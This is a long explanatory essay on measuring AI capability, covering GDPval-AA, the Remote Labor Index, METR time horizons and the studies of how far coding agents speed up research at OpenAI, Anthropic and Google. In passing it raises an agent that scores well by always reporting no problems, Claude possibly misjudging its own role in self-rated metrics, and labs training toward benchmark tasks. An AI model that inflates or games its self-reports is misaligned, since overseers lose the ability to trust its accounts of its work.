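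Artificial Analysis runs its own version of GDPval, called GDPval-AA, on 220 tasks. A panel of judges compares the work of two models at a time, and the results determine each model's Elo rating, as in chess. On a late 2026 leaderboard, Claude Opus 5.5 led with 1,866, followed by Meta's Muse Wonder Full with 1,857, Kimi K3.1 Pro with 1,856 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 with 1,838. The margins of error are around 26 points, so the top three are effectively tied. On the usual Elo scale, Opus 5.5's 28-point lead over Sonnet 5.5 means it would win only about 54% of comparisons between the two. Because GDPval-AA compares models with one another, a high rating doesn't show that a model works as well as a person.

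The Remote Labor Index does make that comparison, using 240 real freelance projects in 23 fields, including architecture, video animation, game development and data analysis (Epoch AI, *Remote Labor Index*). The projects represent more than 6,000 hours of professional work, or about 25 hours each. Human evaluators judge whether an agent's result is at least as good as the paid professional's, and the automation rate is the share of projects that pass. When *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) introduced the test, the best agent had a rate of 2.5%.

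Eight months later, The Decoder reported 16.1% for Claude Fable 5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5. Part of the rise may be due to the harness, also called scaffolding, which was stronger for the newer models according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*.

The leaders on these tests are also strong coding models. Fable 5 was far ahead on Mercor's software benchmark and had about twice the runner-up's rate on the Remote Labor Index. On AA-Briefcase, another agent test run by Artificial Analysis, Sonnet 5.5 was first with 1,811 and Opus 5.5 second with 1,796. Since Anthropic has long focused on code, these results suggest that coding scores are at least some guide to performance on other work.

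But a model can lead a test and still fail most of it. Fable 5 failed about five of every six freelance projects, while Opus 5 later solved nearly all of SWE-bench Verified. The two results aren't directly comparable, because a 25-hour animation project is a much bigger job than a typical bug fix. Some failures may also reflect weak video and 3D modeling skills more than poor judgment. Still, someone who knew only the SWE-bench score would have badly overestimated how much freelance work these models could do.

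Artificial Analysis also publishes indices for particular occupations. Its legal index combines tests of legal knowledge, document analysis, reasoning over long texts and avoiding made-up facts. Other indices cover finance and accounting, healthcare, and strategy and operations. The legal index is more useful to a law firm than a general ranking, but these indices mostly test separate skills the work requires. A model could know the law and read contracts accurately but still give a client poor advice about whether to settle.

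Even tests built from real projects leave out much of a job. In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) reviewed the Remote Labor Index, GDPval and Mercor's APEX-Agents. They expect progress on all three to go along with real usefulness, but point out that the tasks are well defined and fairly self-contained. Someone has already decided what needs doing, collected the files and written the instructions. High scores would therefore not mean AI could take over a whole digital profession.

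### Time horizons

A percentage on a benchmark is hard to interpret without knowing how hard the tasks are. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tries to solve this by measuring difficulty in hours of human work. It pays professionals to do each task and takes an average of the times of those who succeed. It then runs a model on the same tasks and fits a curve to the probability *p* that the model completes a task that takes a person *t* minutes:

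$$\ln\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right) = \alpha - \beta \log_2 t$$

A more capable model has a higher α, and β sets how quickly its success falls as tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which *p* is one half, or 2<sup>α/β</sup> minutes. Requiring more reliability can shorten the horizon a great deal. In a hypothetical case with a β of 0.6 and a 50% horizon of ten hours, the 80% horizon is only about two hours.

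METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* corrects several common misreadings of time horizons. A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, and agents are usually several times faster on the tasks they complete. A model's chance of success also varies among tasks of similar length. GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes, but of the tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always solved about a third, never solved another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The human times are for people new to the project, such as a freelancer or a new hire, and an employee who knew the code could often finish sooner.

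Most of METR's tasks are in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can score them. When METR studied other fields, it found similar exponential growth in time horizons, but the horizons differed greatly in length. It expects horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work. It also found that agents did much worse when it judged their work as a whole instead of scoring it automatically. A model with an eight-hour horizon on METR's tasks may therefore have a horizon of minutes in another profession.

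Critics have objected to the choice of tasks since METR published its first plot in March 2025. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* points out that no model in the original study succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half of the tasks, which METR considered more like real work. It argues that this should have been the headline result. The objection is fair, but those models are now very old, so their results are weak evidence of how today's models would do on the same tasks.

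*How to game the METR plot*, a December 2025 post, raised a different problem, that labs could train for METR's tasks. Most of the tasks between one minute and 16 hours long come from a collection whose descriptions are public. Many of the medium-length ones are security puzzles or machine learning exercises, and there are few enough of them that a lab could buy similar tasks from a vendor and train on those. OpenAI had said publicly that it was targeting security and machine learning skills, but these are valuable to a lab anyway, so that doesn't mean it was trying to game the plot.

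By early 2026, the best models had also begun to exceed what the tasks could reliably measure. Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) reports time horizons of about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, which was released two and a half months later. The confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, cautions against taking the 12-hour figure literally, because the suite had few very long tasks and people had often estimated their lengths instead of measuring them. METR warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

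### Reanalyzing the data

METR's formula assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) tested this in October with METR's 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. It replaced log<sub>2</sub> *t* in the formula with a flexible curve fitted to the data, which can rise steeply at some task lengths and stay flat at others.

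The curve was nearly flat between two and 30 minutes and close to a straight line elsewhere, so a 30-minute task in this collection was hardly more difficult for AI than a two-minute one. A model whose horizon grows from three minutes to 30 has therefore improved much less than one whose horizon grows from 30 minutes to five hours, although both horizons have grown tenfold. Nguyen and Fithian's versions predicted held-out results better than the standard method on all 12 of their measures. Most of the gain in prediction came from models of the GPT-4 era, whose horizons were in the flat stretch.

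Nguyen and Fithian don't challenge the exponential trend. When they rescaled their own estimates of each system's ability to fit METR's chart, the two series were almost identical. The chart thus seems to be a good record of how ability on these tasks has grown, even if the minutes on its vertical axis are sometimes misleading. But Nguyen and Fithian deliberately assume that the tasks are representative of real work, so their results aren't evidence for or against that assumption. They also warn that the straight line may not continue for tasks longer than the current ones, which take people up to about 30 hours.

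The human times are another source of error. METR lacked usable measurements for 29% of the tasks and used an expert's value instead. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the horizons with this uncertainty included. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%, but the horizons changed more. Counting people's failed attempts raised them by 28% to 47%, and an error in human times as large as the typical difference between people could lengthen or shorten them by a factor of 2.3. METR may also have given its hardest tasks to its best people, a possibility that remains untested. The times for those tasks would then be too short compared with the others, which could distort the doubling time as well.

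### METR's longer tasks and tests of judgment

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 20, 2026) reports METR's new results for public models. The rest of the title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure." The new suite includes tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones, along with more open-ended work, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which summarizes reporting by MIT Technology Review.

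The exponential trend continued. Citing The Information, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the horizon now doubles every 3.6 months. METR (2026) earlier calculated a doubling time of 196 days for models from 2019 to 2025. Horizons grow tenfold in a year at the newer rate, compared with a little less than fourfold at the older one.

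The length of the models' time horizons is less certain than the direction of the trend. METR estimated how long the new tasks would take people, and if those estimates were 50% too high for the longest tasks, the best models' horizons would be too long by a similar amount. The growth rate would also be too high, because older models' horizons depend mostly on shorter tasks with better measurements. But only a very large error would make slow growth look like a tenfold yearly increase.

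METR also tested two kinds of judgment that matter in AI research. In one test, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

But the evaluation designs had improved. Newsroom America reports that METR rated Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar," while models from a year earlier were "clearly below the bar." In Faisal's harsher account, no model cleared it. If the rating and the researchers' verdict are both right, the bar must be lower than METR's standard for evaluations it would use. That standard is demanding, since METR's staff design evaluations for a living and probably discard many of their own ideas.

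The two tests show that a model can complete a week of well-specified technical work and still do poorly at deciding what is worth measuring, but they are too few to establish how far judgment in general lags behind coding. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, wasn't surprised by the contrast and welcomed the more creative tests. Matt Putz, a METR researcher, expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish. A program can't score a new evaluation, so each data point takes hours of an expert's time, and the expert's standards may change from one year to the next.

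### Benchmark horizons and real work at OpenAI and Google

A day after METR's update, *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared benchmark horizons with data OpenAI and Google had published about their own use of AI. At 80% reliability, the benchmark horizon was 33 times as long as the horizon in OpenAI's internal work and 41 times as long as the horizon in Google's. Ratios based on *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario of very rapid progress, were 111 and 114. Naam attributes these gaps partly to the selection effect. Evaluators need tasks that a machine can mark as a success or failure, and these tend to be tidier than real work.

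Naam also estimates that the best model available on September 1 had an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours, 133 times OpenAI's internal figure and 177 times Google's. The internal horizons are therefore about 12 minutes for OpenAI and nine minutes for Google. If the ratios of 33 and 41 use the same internal figures, the benchmark horizons behind them are between six and seven hours.

One of the three objections Naam lists is that the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) may not be the ideal measure. METR's old suite couldn't measure the newest models reliably, so Naam estimated their time horizons from their ECI scores, which makes the benchmark side of the comparison a prediction. At roughly five ECI points per doubling of the time horizon, an uncertainty as wide as Epoch's interval for Gemini 3 Pro would correspond to a factor of about 2.6, which is a large error but much too small to explain a factor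 of 33.

The objection that Anthropic may be far ahead applies mostly to the ratios of 133 and 177, which compare the best model from any lab with what employees at OpenAI and Google experienced. The ratios of 33 and 41 are about four times smaller because they compare each company's internal data with estimates for the same models. Anthropic's own staff might still get much more out of its models. Naam says Anthropic hasn't published data as detailed as OpenAI's and argues that it should.

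The last objection is that METR's tasks have known solutions, while some real tasks are impossible. An employee may ask an agent to find a bug that isn't there or to implement an idea that can't work. Take the made-up model with horizons of ten hours at 50% and two hours at 80%, and suppose that 15% of its real tasks are impossible, whatever their length. To succeed at 80% of all tasks, it must succeed at 94% of the possible ones. Its 80% horizon drops from two hours to about 24 minutes, while its 50% horizon drops only from ten hours to about six and a half. If 20% of the tasks were impossible, it would have no 80% horizon.

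OpenAI's own success rate on research tasks that take a person two to four hours fits this explanation. It rose from 23% in March to 46% in October, and the October figure implies a 50% horizon of very roughly two and a half hours. That is more than ten times the 80% horizon of 12 minutes, while the ratio was only five in the made-up example without impossible tasks. If GPT-6 Astra's horizon of a work week on METR's suite is measured at 50%, as METR's headline figures usually are, the gap at 50% is about 16-fold. So using 80% makes the gap look about twice as large, but it is big at either level.

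The human hours may not be comparable either. METR's times are for newcomers, while a lab would naturally think of how long a task takes its own staff. If a newcomer needs five hours for something an employee does in one, a five-hour METR task and a one-hour task at OpenAI are the same amount of work, and the ratio shrinks by a factor of five. The ratio may also be unstable because the internal horizons are so short. Twelve and nine minutes both fall in the range where Nguyen and Fithian found that METR's tasks hardly get harder as they get longer. If lab work behaves the same way, a small improvement in a model could stretch its horizon from 12 minutes to 30 and cut the ratio by more than half.

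The figures therefore aren't directly comparable, and their ratio of 33 doesn't measure how much benchmarks exaggerate ability. Nobody knows how large each correction should be, and some overlap, but together they probably wouldn't remove the whole gap. OpenAI also reported that its models do worse on tasks from employees than on the easier, more verifiable tasks in METR's original suite. The lower internal figures are more useful for deciding what to delegate, because real work includes vague requests and impossible tasks.

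Naam also finds that the gap is widening, which would be more serious for anyone who extrapolates METR's trend. If METR's hours and OpenAI's differed only by a constant factor, the two horizons would still grow at the same rate. But Naam finds that OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than the benchmarks predicted. However, OpenAI's success rate on the longer tasks rose from 23% to 46% in seven months. With the same β of 0.6, that means the horizon doubled about every four months, close to METR's rate. Impossible tasks could explain the difference, since they hold down an 80% horizon even as a model gets much better at everything else. Employees may also have given the agents harder work as they came to trust them, which would make progress look slower than it was.

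## How much coding agents speed up research inside the labs

Even a reliable success rate on delegated tasks doesn't show how much faster a lab's research moves. An agent could finish half of what researchers give it and save them very little time, because the tasks were minor or because checking the results took as long as doing the work. The research speedup is a lab's actual pace relative to the pace the same people would manage with the same chips and no AI. Nobody can observe the pace without AI, so labs measure related things instead.

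In a July note on measuring agents, METR (2026) separates AI's contributions to research from the faster growth in capabilities that should result. Reports of contributions tend to feature successes, and the contributions are hard to compare with human effort. Growth in time horizons or ECI scores is a more direct measure of the speedup, but it can be measured only once a new model exists. Researchers must then work out how much of any faster growth came from people, computing power and AI. OpenAI has published the most detail about what agents contribute, while the main evidence of acceleration comes from METR's study of Anthropic.

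### What OpenAI's researchers delegate

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, describes how its research organization used coding agents from January to August. OpenAI counts everyone in that organization as a researcher, including people who manage projects or build infrastructure. It sorted the agents' tokens using a list of six phases of AI research that Epoch AI had drawn up:

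| Phase | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Decide | Which projects to start or continue, and where to put resources |
| Design | Research ideas and engineering plans |
| Build | Code and datasets |
| Run | Training runs, evaluations, hardware and serving models |
| Analyze | Experiments, models, deployment and outside work |
| Communicate | Findings, feedback, status and decisions |

In January, agents mostly wrote code for research and infrastructure, which belongs to the building phase. That use kept growing, and agents also monitored training runs much more and gave more technical help. High-level planning was still a tiny fraction of their output in August.

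Token counts are a poor measure of importance, because a decision to drop a project may take one sentence while the code for an experiment may take thousands of lines. Planning would make up a small share of tokens even if agents did a lot of it. But OpenAI also says that people still set its research priorities and judge which ideas to pursue, so agents probably play only a small part in planning.

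The report suggests that researchers now ask their colleagues for technical help less often. They posted less in one of the main channels for asking other teams for help, and OpenAI doesn't believe the questions moved to another channel run by people. Attendance also fell at office hours for troubleshooting experiments, and one team stopped holding them. Researchers who stop asking their colleagues have presumably found answers elsewhere, so this decline is better evidence that agents help than high usage alone, which could mean that people run agents without getting much from them.

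Before June, OpenAI's agents ran for fewer hours in total than its researchers worked. By mid-August, they ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every human workday. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* converts this to 24.8 hours of agent time per eight-hour human day. The figure includes agents started by other agents. It measures running time, so a researcher who runs three agents for a full workday adds three agent-workdays, whether or not the agents accomplish anything.

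Use grew quickly after that. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), which summarizes OpenAI's November report, puts the October average at 5.7 agent-workdays per researcher per day. The median researcher's daily use was worth $2,400, up from a little over $600 in mid-August. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the heaviest users reached $23,000 a day. OpenAI calculated these amounts at the list prices outside customers pay. Its researchers don't pay those prices, so the amounts don't show that they consider the work worth the price. Switching to a more expensive model would also raise the amounts without any extra work.

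In a survey of 101 people, the median respondent said they would give up 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to frontier agents. If six people with agents are worth as much as ten without, each of the six is about 1.7 times as productive. This probably overestimates the speedup, because a team that loses 40% of its people may lose less than 40% of its output, and because the choice was hypothetical.

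### Where the agents succeed and fail

OpenAI used an AI agent to judge whether other agents succeeded at their tasks. OpenAI grouped the tasks by an estimate of how long a person would need and excluded those with uncertain outcomes. From January to July, success generally rose at several levels of difficulty. But researchers still intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks estimated to take a person four to eight hours.

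OpenAI's November report, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), extended the measurements to October. According to The Rundown AI, agents' success rate without human intervention rose between March and October from 23% to 46% on two-to-four-hour tasks and from 13% to 35% on four-to-eight-hour tasks.

How much time this saves depends on the work that remains for people. If a researcher would need *T* minutes to do a task by hand, spends *c* minutes writing the request and checking the result, and has to start over when the agent fails, the expected time with an agent that succeeds with probability *p* is

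$$c + (1 - p)\,T$$

Delegating saves time only if the success rate *p* is greater than *c*/*T*. Suppose a task takes three hours by hand (*T*), and the request and checking take 50 minutes (*c*). At the March success rate of 23%, delegating would take about 189 minutes on average, slightly longer than doing the job by hand. At 46% it would take about 147 minutes, a saving of 18%. Doubling the success rate therefore needn't double the pace of research. Researchers may save more than this, because they can often reuse part of a failed attempt and can do other things while an agent works.

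The November report found that agents' success varied widely between kinds of technical work. Udinmwen reports that agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running a finished model to answer requests). Someone who knew only that OpenAI's models were excellent at coding might have expected the opposite.

Part of the difference may come from what counts as success. If nine out of ten training runs are healthy, an agent that always reported no problems would be right 90% of the time. Inference code has to return correct answers, run fast and work with the rest of a large system, so an agent has many more ways to fail. The two sets of tasks may also differ in length. OpenAI's percentages show that the agents still fail at some important software work most of the time, but they don't measure how much worse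 the agents are at one skill than at the other.

The weak results on inference code suggest that having a check isn't enough. The code's speed and output are fairly easy to test, and a lab could in principle use them as rewards in reinforcement learning, so the verifier's law implies that results should be good. But the lab also needs many tasks at the right difficulty, and realistic copies of its serving systems may be expensive to build and run.

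Anthropic reported that Claude succeeded at 76% of the company's hardest and least-specified coding tasks in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months, according to Tom's Hardware. That figure isn't comparable with OpenAI's 46%, because the companies chose different tasks and defined success differently. Anthropic also asks each new model to make some training code run faster. Claude Opus 4 roughly tripled the code's speed in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. Engineers have presumably already removed most such inefficiencies from the code for Anthropic's largest training runs, so the result doesn't mean that the company can now train models 52 times as fast.

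### Changes in what researchers delegate

OpenAI's success rates can also change without any change in the models. Suppose agents succeed at 60% of clearly specified tasks and 20% of vague ones. If researchers delegate equal numbers of each, the overall success rate is 40%. If they learn to keep most of the vague tasks for themselves, so that four out of five delegated tasks are clear, the rate rises to 52%. The Rundown AI notes that both stronger models and better choices about what to delegate could explain the improvement from March to October.

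Better choices of task are unlikely to explain the whole increase. With the same made-up rates, going from 23% to 46% would require the share of clear tasks to rise from under 8% to 65%. OpenAI also found that researchers were delegating longer and more high-level tasks over time, which would tend to lower the success rate. It grouped tasks by length, so the added length has little effect on the comparison, but a three-hour task in October may have been vaguer than one in March.

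The classifier's exclusions are harder to correct for. It could classify a task only if it could determine the outcome, which is easiest for work with a clear result, such as a repaired script. Advice about which experiment to run next is more likely to be excluded as uncertain. Tasks that researchers never give to agents don't appear at all. The 46% is therefore a success rate for delegated tasks of a certain length whose outcomes the classifier could determine, not the share of OpenAI's research that agents can do.

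In OpenAI's interviews, researchers criticized the agents' research judgment and complained about "AI slop." They said people had come up with the ideas they discussed behind GPT-6 Astra, but that Codex had helped produce key insights about pretraining for GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" that people would keep their advantage in ideas. These are opinions from a few employees, but they suggest that the agents were starting to contribute more than code.

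### Code volume and personal productivity

Anthropic's most quoted measure is how much code its contributors merge per day. In the second quarter of 2026, they merged eight times as much per day as they had between 2021 and 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the true gain in productivity, because lines of code measure quantity rather than quality. Agents may write longer programs than people would, or write code that nobody would have bothered to write by hand.

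Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, asked what an eightfold increase would mean for research if each line were as good and as concise as before. Under several standard economic models, a researcher's total output came out more than twice as high. A simple formula gives an idea of how eight can shrink to two:

$$R = C^{a}\, W^{1-a}$$

Here *R* is research output, *C* is the amount of code, *W* is all the other work and *a* is the importance of code. If *a* is one third and the other work stays the same, eight times the code gives 8<sup>1/3</sup>, or twice the research output. If half of the new code is padding, the useful amount grows only fourfold and research output rises to about 1.6 times its original level. Kwa presents the conclusion as a personal opinion that others at METR dispute. Kwa had Claude check the math, but no second person checked it.

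Employees give even larger estimates when asked directly. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explains that a fourfold gain would mean Anthropic had no preference between keeping its AI systems and having no AI but technical staff who did everything four times as fast, including meetings and thinking. Redwood considered that very unlikely. By October, Anthropic's staff were voting in informal polls that the best internal model made them 12 times faster on average, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026). METR treated those polls as very loose evidence.

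METR had already criticized Anthropic's use of staff surveys. In a May review of the company's February risk report, METR (2026) found that the survey results gave little evidence about overall risk because of the small sample, the framing and the coarse answer options. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no." METR agreed that the risk from Claude Opus 4.6 was very low, but based that conclusion only on other evidence.

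A controlled trial would be better than a survey. Developers list tasks in advance, and researchers randomly choose which ones they may do with AI and compare how long the tasks take. But METR (2026) reported in February that 30% to 50% of the developers in its trial were holding back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. The trial therefore missed many of the tasks that AI would have sped up most, a problem that gets worse as agents improve, and METR considered its estimate a probable lower bound.

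Another way to measure the speedup is to count experiments, but computing power limits how many a lab can run. In August, OpenAI ran more experiments per active experimenter than at any time since tracking began in January 2025. The company's computing power had also grown a lot by then, so agents may explain only part of the increase.

OpenAI's researchers quickly found other uses for chips freed by an unplanned restriction that month. OpenAI had limited work on its Astra model to more secure environments after early signs that Astra might have critical hacking abilities. In the reinforcement learning work that OpenAI analyzed, the computing power used for Astra-class models fell by 59% in a week, and about 85% of the freed computing power went to other models. If experiments were already waiting for chips, agents that write experiments faster will partly just increase the number waiting.

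### METR's measurements at Anthropic

METR tried to measure the pace of progress itself in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked at Anthropic for 11 weeks. They held about 15 interviews and studied data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens. The team saw scores for unreleased models but didn't ask to use the models.

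METR's main measure was Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, called AECI. It compared how fast the scores of Anthropic's models rose before and after October 2025. In its simplest form, the comparison is

$$C(t) = \begin{cases} C_0 + r\,(t - T) & \text{before } T \\ C_0 + k\,r\,(t - T) & \text{after } T \end{cases}$$

Here *C* is capability at time *t*, *T* is October 2025, *C*<sub>0</sub> is capability at that point, *r* is the earlier rate of growth and *k* is the factor by which that rate increased. METR estimated *k* at 1.9, so Anthropic made about two years' worth of its earlier progress in one year. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) puts the newer trend on METR's chart at about 29 points a year and the earlier one at about 15.

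The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8, but Brinsa explains that it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of models or the assumptions behind the index. When METR changed its assumption about how task difficulty is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1, which would mean almost no acceleration, to 2.9. Most of the alternative assumptions fit the data about equally well.

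Data on unreleased models make a lasting acceleration more believable. METR dated each model by when most Anthropic employees could use it, which put released and unreleased models on the same timeline. The newer internal models continued along a steeper line, and adding them raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. The public models alone could also be explained by a single big jump with Mythos and otherwise unchanged progress, as Mowshowitz (2026) acknowledges in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Dprkay found that a jump with Mythos followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier rate also fits the chart well. Part of the 1.9 could therefore be a one-time gain from a larger family of models, but the slope seems to have changed too.

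METR's estimate fell from 1.9 to 1.4 when it included models from all developers, and METR offered two possible explanations. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, which would make the later growth look faster than it was. Or Anthropic's models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. If other labs train heavily for a test, the index will rate that test as easier than it is, and Anthropic's progress on it may count for less. The first explanation would make 1.4 the better estimate, and the second would favor 1.9. New tests that no lab could have trained for would help decide between them.

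Drawing on the index and other evidence, most of the METR team concluded that progress on well-specified tasks was about twice as fast as before, though METR said it wouldn't be surprised if the figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times. Mowshowitz notes that METR hadn't expected to find substantial acceleration, so its conclusion probably doesn't just reflect what it already believed.

News reports often left out the restriction to well-specified tasks. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026), for example, says that Anthropic was developing its AI systems about twice as quickly as a year earlier. METR's figures concern tasks with clear instructions and gradable results, and METR considers the link to broader abilities uncertain. If reinforcement learning on checkable tasks improved faster than other parts of training, the index could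 rise twice as fast while models' judgment improved no faster than before. The best models also increasingly score near the maximum on Anthropic's benchmarks.

Pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after pretraining, is another way to track progress and doesn't depend on such tests. It is lower when the model gives more probability to the words that come next. OpenAI published its trend in November, and Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, responded with the company's in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Kaplan points out that loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, so it would miss much of the progress that matters for coding agents. But if loss fell faster after October 2025 while computing power kept growing at the same rate, that would show that the acceleration went beyond training for well-specified tasks.

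### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

METR guesses, with substantial uncertainty, that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. It is confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause, which *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) also reports. But METR thinks other factors probably played a large part in late 2025, when the acceleration began. One Anthropic researcher said hiring was probably the biggest factor behind the speedup. Another said people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, but now try far more ideas.

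The 80% applies to the increase in pace, not to all of Anthropic's progress. At 1.9 times the earlier rate, the increase is 0.9. If AI supplied 80% of that, Anthropic would have moved at 1.18 times the earlier rate without the added help, and AI made progress about 1.6 times as fast as it would have been. The same calculation for METR's other estimates gives a wide range:

| Pace relative to the earlier rate | Pace without the added AI help | Speedup from the added AI help |
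|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 1.02 | 1.1 |
| 1.4 | 1.08 | 1.3 |
| 1.9 | 1.18 | 1.6 |
| 2.9 | 1.38 | 2.1 |

METR didn't make a separate guess about AI's share for each row, so the table only shows how much the answer depends on the first column. The table also leaves out the help Anthropic's researchers were already getting from AI before October 2025. If that help had made them 1.2 times as fast, the total speedup in the third row would be about 1.9.

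The blogger nostalgebraist gives a rival explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*. OpenAI's ECI scores also began rising about twice as fast in 2024, around the time it introduced reasoning models, which are trained with reinforcement learning to work through a problem before answering. Nobody credited coding agents then, because they weren't good enough. Anthropic's scores showed no such change until late 2025. Each company's rate of improvement has therefore doubled once, and Anthropic's doubling could have come from the same improvement in training, a year later.

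METR's view is partly compatible with this, since METR also doubts that AI caused most of the acceleration in late 2025. The disagreement is about why the fast pace continued. A better training method could have permanently raised Anthropic's rate of progress, as seems to have happened at OpenAI. Or the effect of the new method could have faded while agents became the main cause. If agents are responsible, progress over the next few models should keep accelerating as the agents improve, whereas a single change in training should leave progress steady at the new rate. A year of scores from a few models is too little data to tell which explanation is right.

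METR saw evidence that might help settle this, but Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative, including key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. This reason is plausible, because a list of what recently sped up Anthropic's training would be useful to OpenAI. METR acknowledged that readers must therefore rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal."

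Some doubt would remain even with access to the redacted data. METR says that much of it had several plausible interpretations and that Anthropic's researchers were uncertain how to combine them. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, agreed with many of METR's conclusions but wrote that it was "hard to say exactly how much" AI was speeding up the company's research.

METR also disclosed possible pressures on its independence. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. METR noted that it could lose access to companies in the future if it criticized redactions. Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between safety and capabilities before METR had reached any conclusion. A second assessment by a different group would be more valuable for these reasons, though none of this suggests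 that METR exaggerated the acceleration.

### Anthropic's factor of two

In August, Anthropic said in a public report on the risks from its models that AI was making its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast as it would be without AI. Benzinga (2026) reported that Anthropic was less confident in this judgment than before, because its most concrete tests had begun to saturate.

The private version of the report, which METR read, was less definite. According to Brinsa, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two."

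The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the uncertainty in any of these estimates, but it matters because Anthropic uses a doubling of its pace as a threshold for concern. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Mowshowitz quotes a stronger view from Cotra, who concluded from the assessment and Anthropic's policy that the company seemed to have already crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

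An imprecise measurement can't show exactly when a lab crosses a line like this. A company will probably act late if it waits until the lower end of the interval is above two, and may act long before it needs to if it acts when the upper end reaches two. The private report gave a central estimate and reasons it could be wrong in either direction, which would have given the public a better basis for that decision than a statement of which side of the line Anthropic was on.

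In September, Anthropic began publishing *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which tracks how much of its research and development AI performs, how well people oversee the agents, and how the company allocates computing power. The Rundown AI reports that Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from under 1% in February. Claude leads a task when it completes most of it from a broad prompt, with a person supervising. This measure weights tasks by human working time and relies partly on Claude's ratings, so Claude could distort the result by misjudging its own role.

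If Claude's 26% of the work took no human time, people would have 74% left and, with no other help, could finish everything about 1.35 times as fast. The real effect should be smaller because people still supervise Claude's share. If METR's speedup of about 1.6 is right, a good part of it must come from tasks that people still lead with AI's help. This agrees with METR's finding that AI couldn't yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training, though Anthropic's staff described "signs of life" there.

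### Google's data and what no lab has measured

Google published data on its internal use of AI in the model card for Gemini 4 Argon, and Naam compared this data with benchmark horizons. Google's internal 80% horizon was slightly shorter than OpenAI's, but this is weak evidence about which company has better agents, because each chose its own tasks and decided what counted as success. Google's figures concern reliability, so they aren't evidence for or against METR's finding that Anthropic's progress has accelerated.

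Data from OpenAI and Google support the view that agents are useful for bounded technical work but unreliable as tasks get longer. At OpenAI, success was lower on four-to-eight-hour tasks than on two-to-four-hour tasks in both March and October. OpenAI's interviews and METR's study both found that people still do most of the choosing and directing. At Anthropic, capabilities seem to be growing faster than before, and AI is probably an important reason. OpenAI's November report includes its own version of the ECI, so readers may eventually be able to compare the two companies' pace directly, if both publish enough about how they calculate their scores.

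No lab has measured how fast it would progress without agents. A lab could come closer to measuring this by giving a new internal model to a randomly chosen half of its research teams a few months before the rest. Each team would need its own computing budget so that faster teams couldn't slow the others down by taking their chips. The lab would also have to keep useful ideas from spreading between the two groups, which would slow its own research, and wait long enough to see which teams' ideas improved a model. Few labs would want to accept that slowdown while competing with others.

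## Could coding skill alone drive recursive self-improvement?

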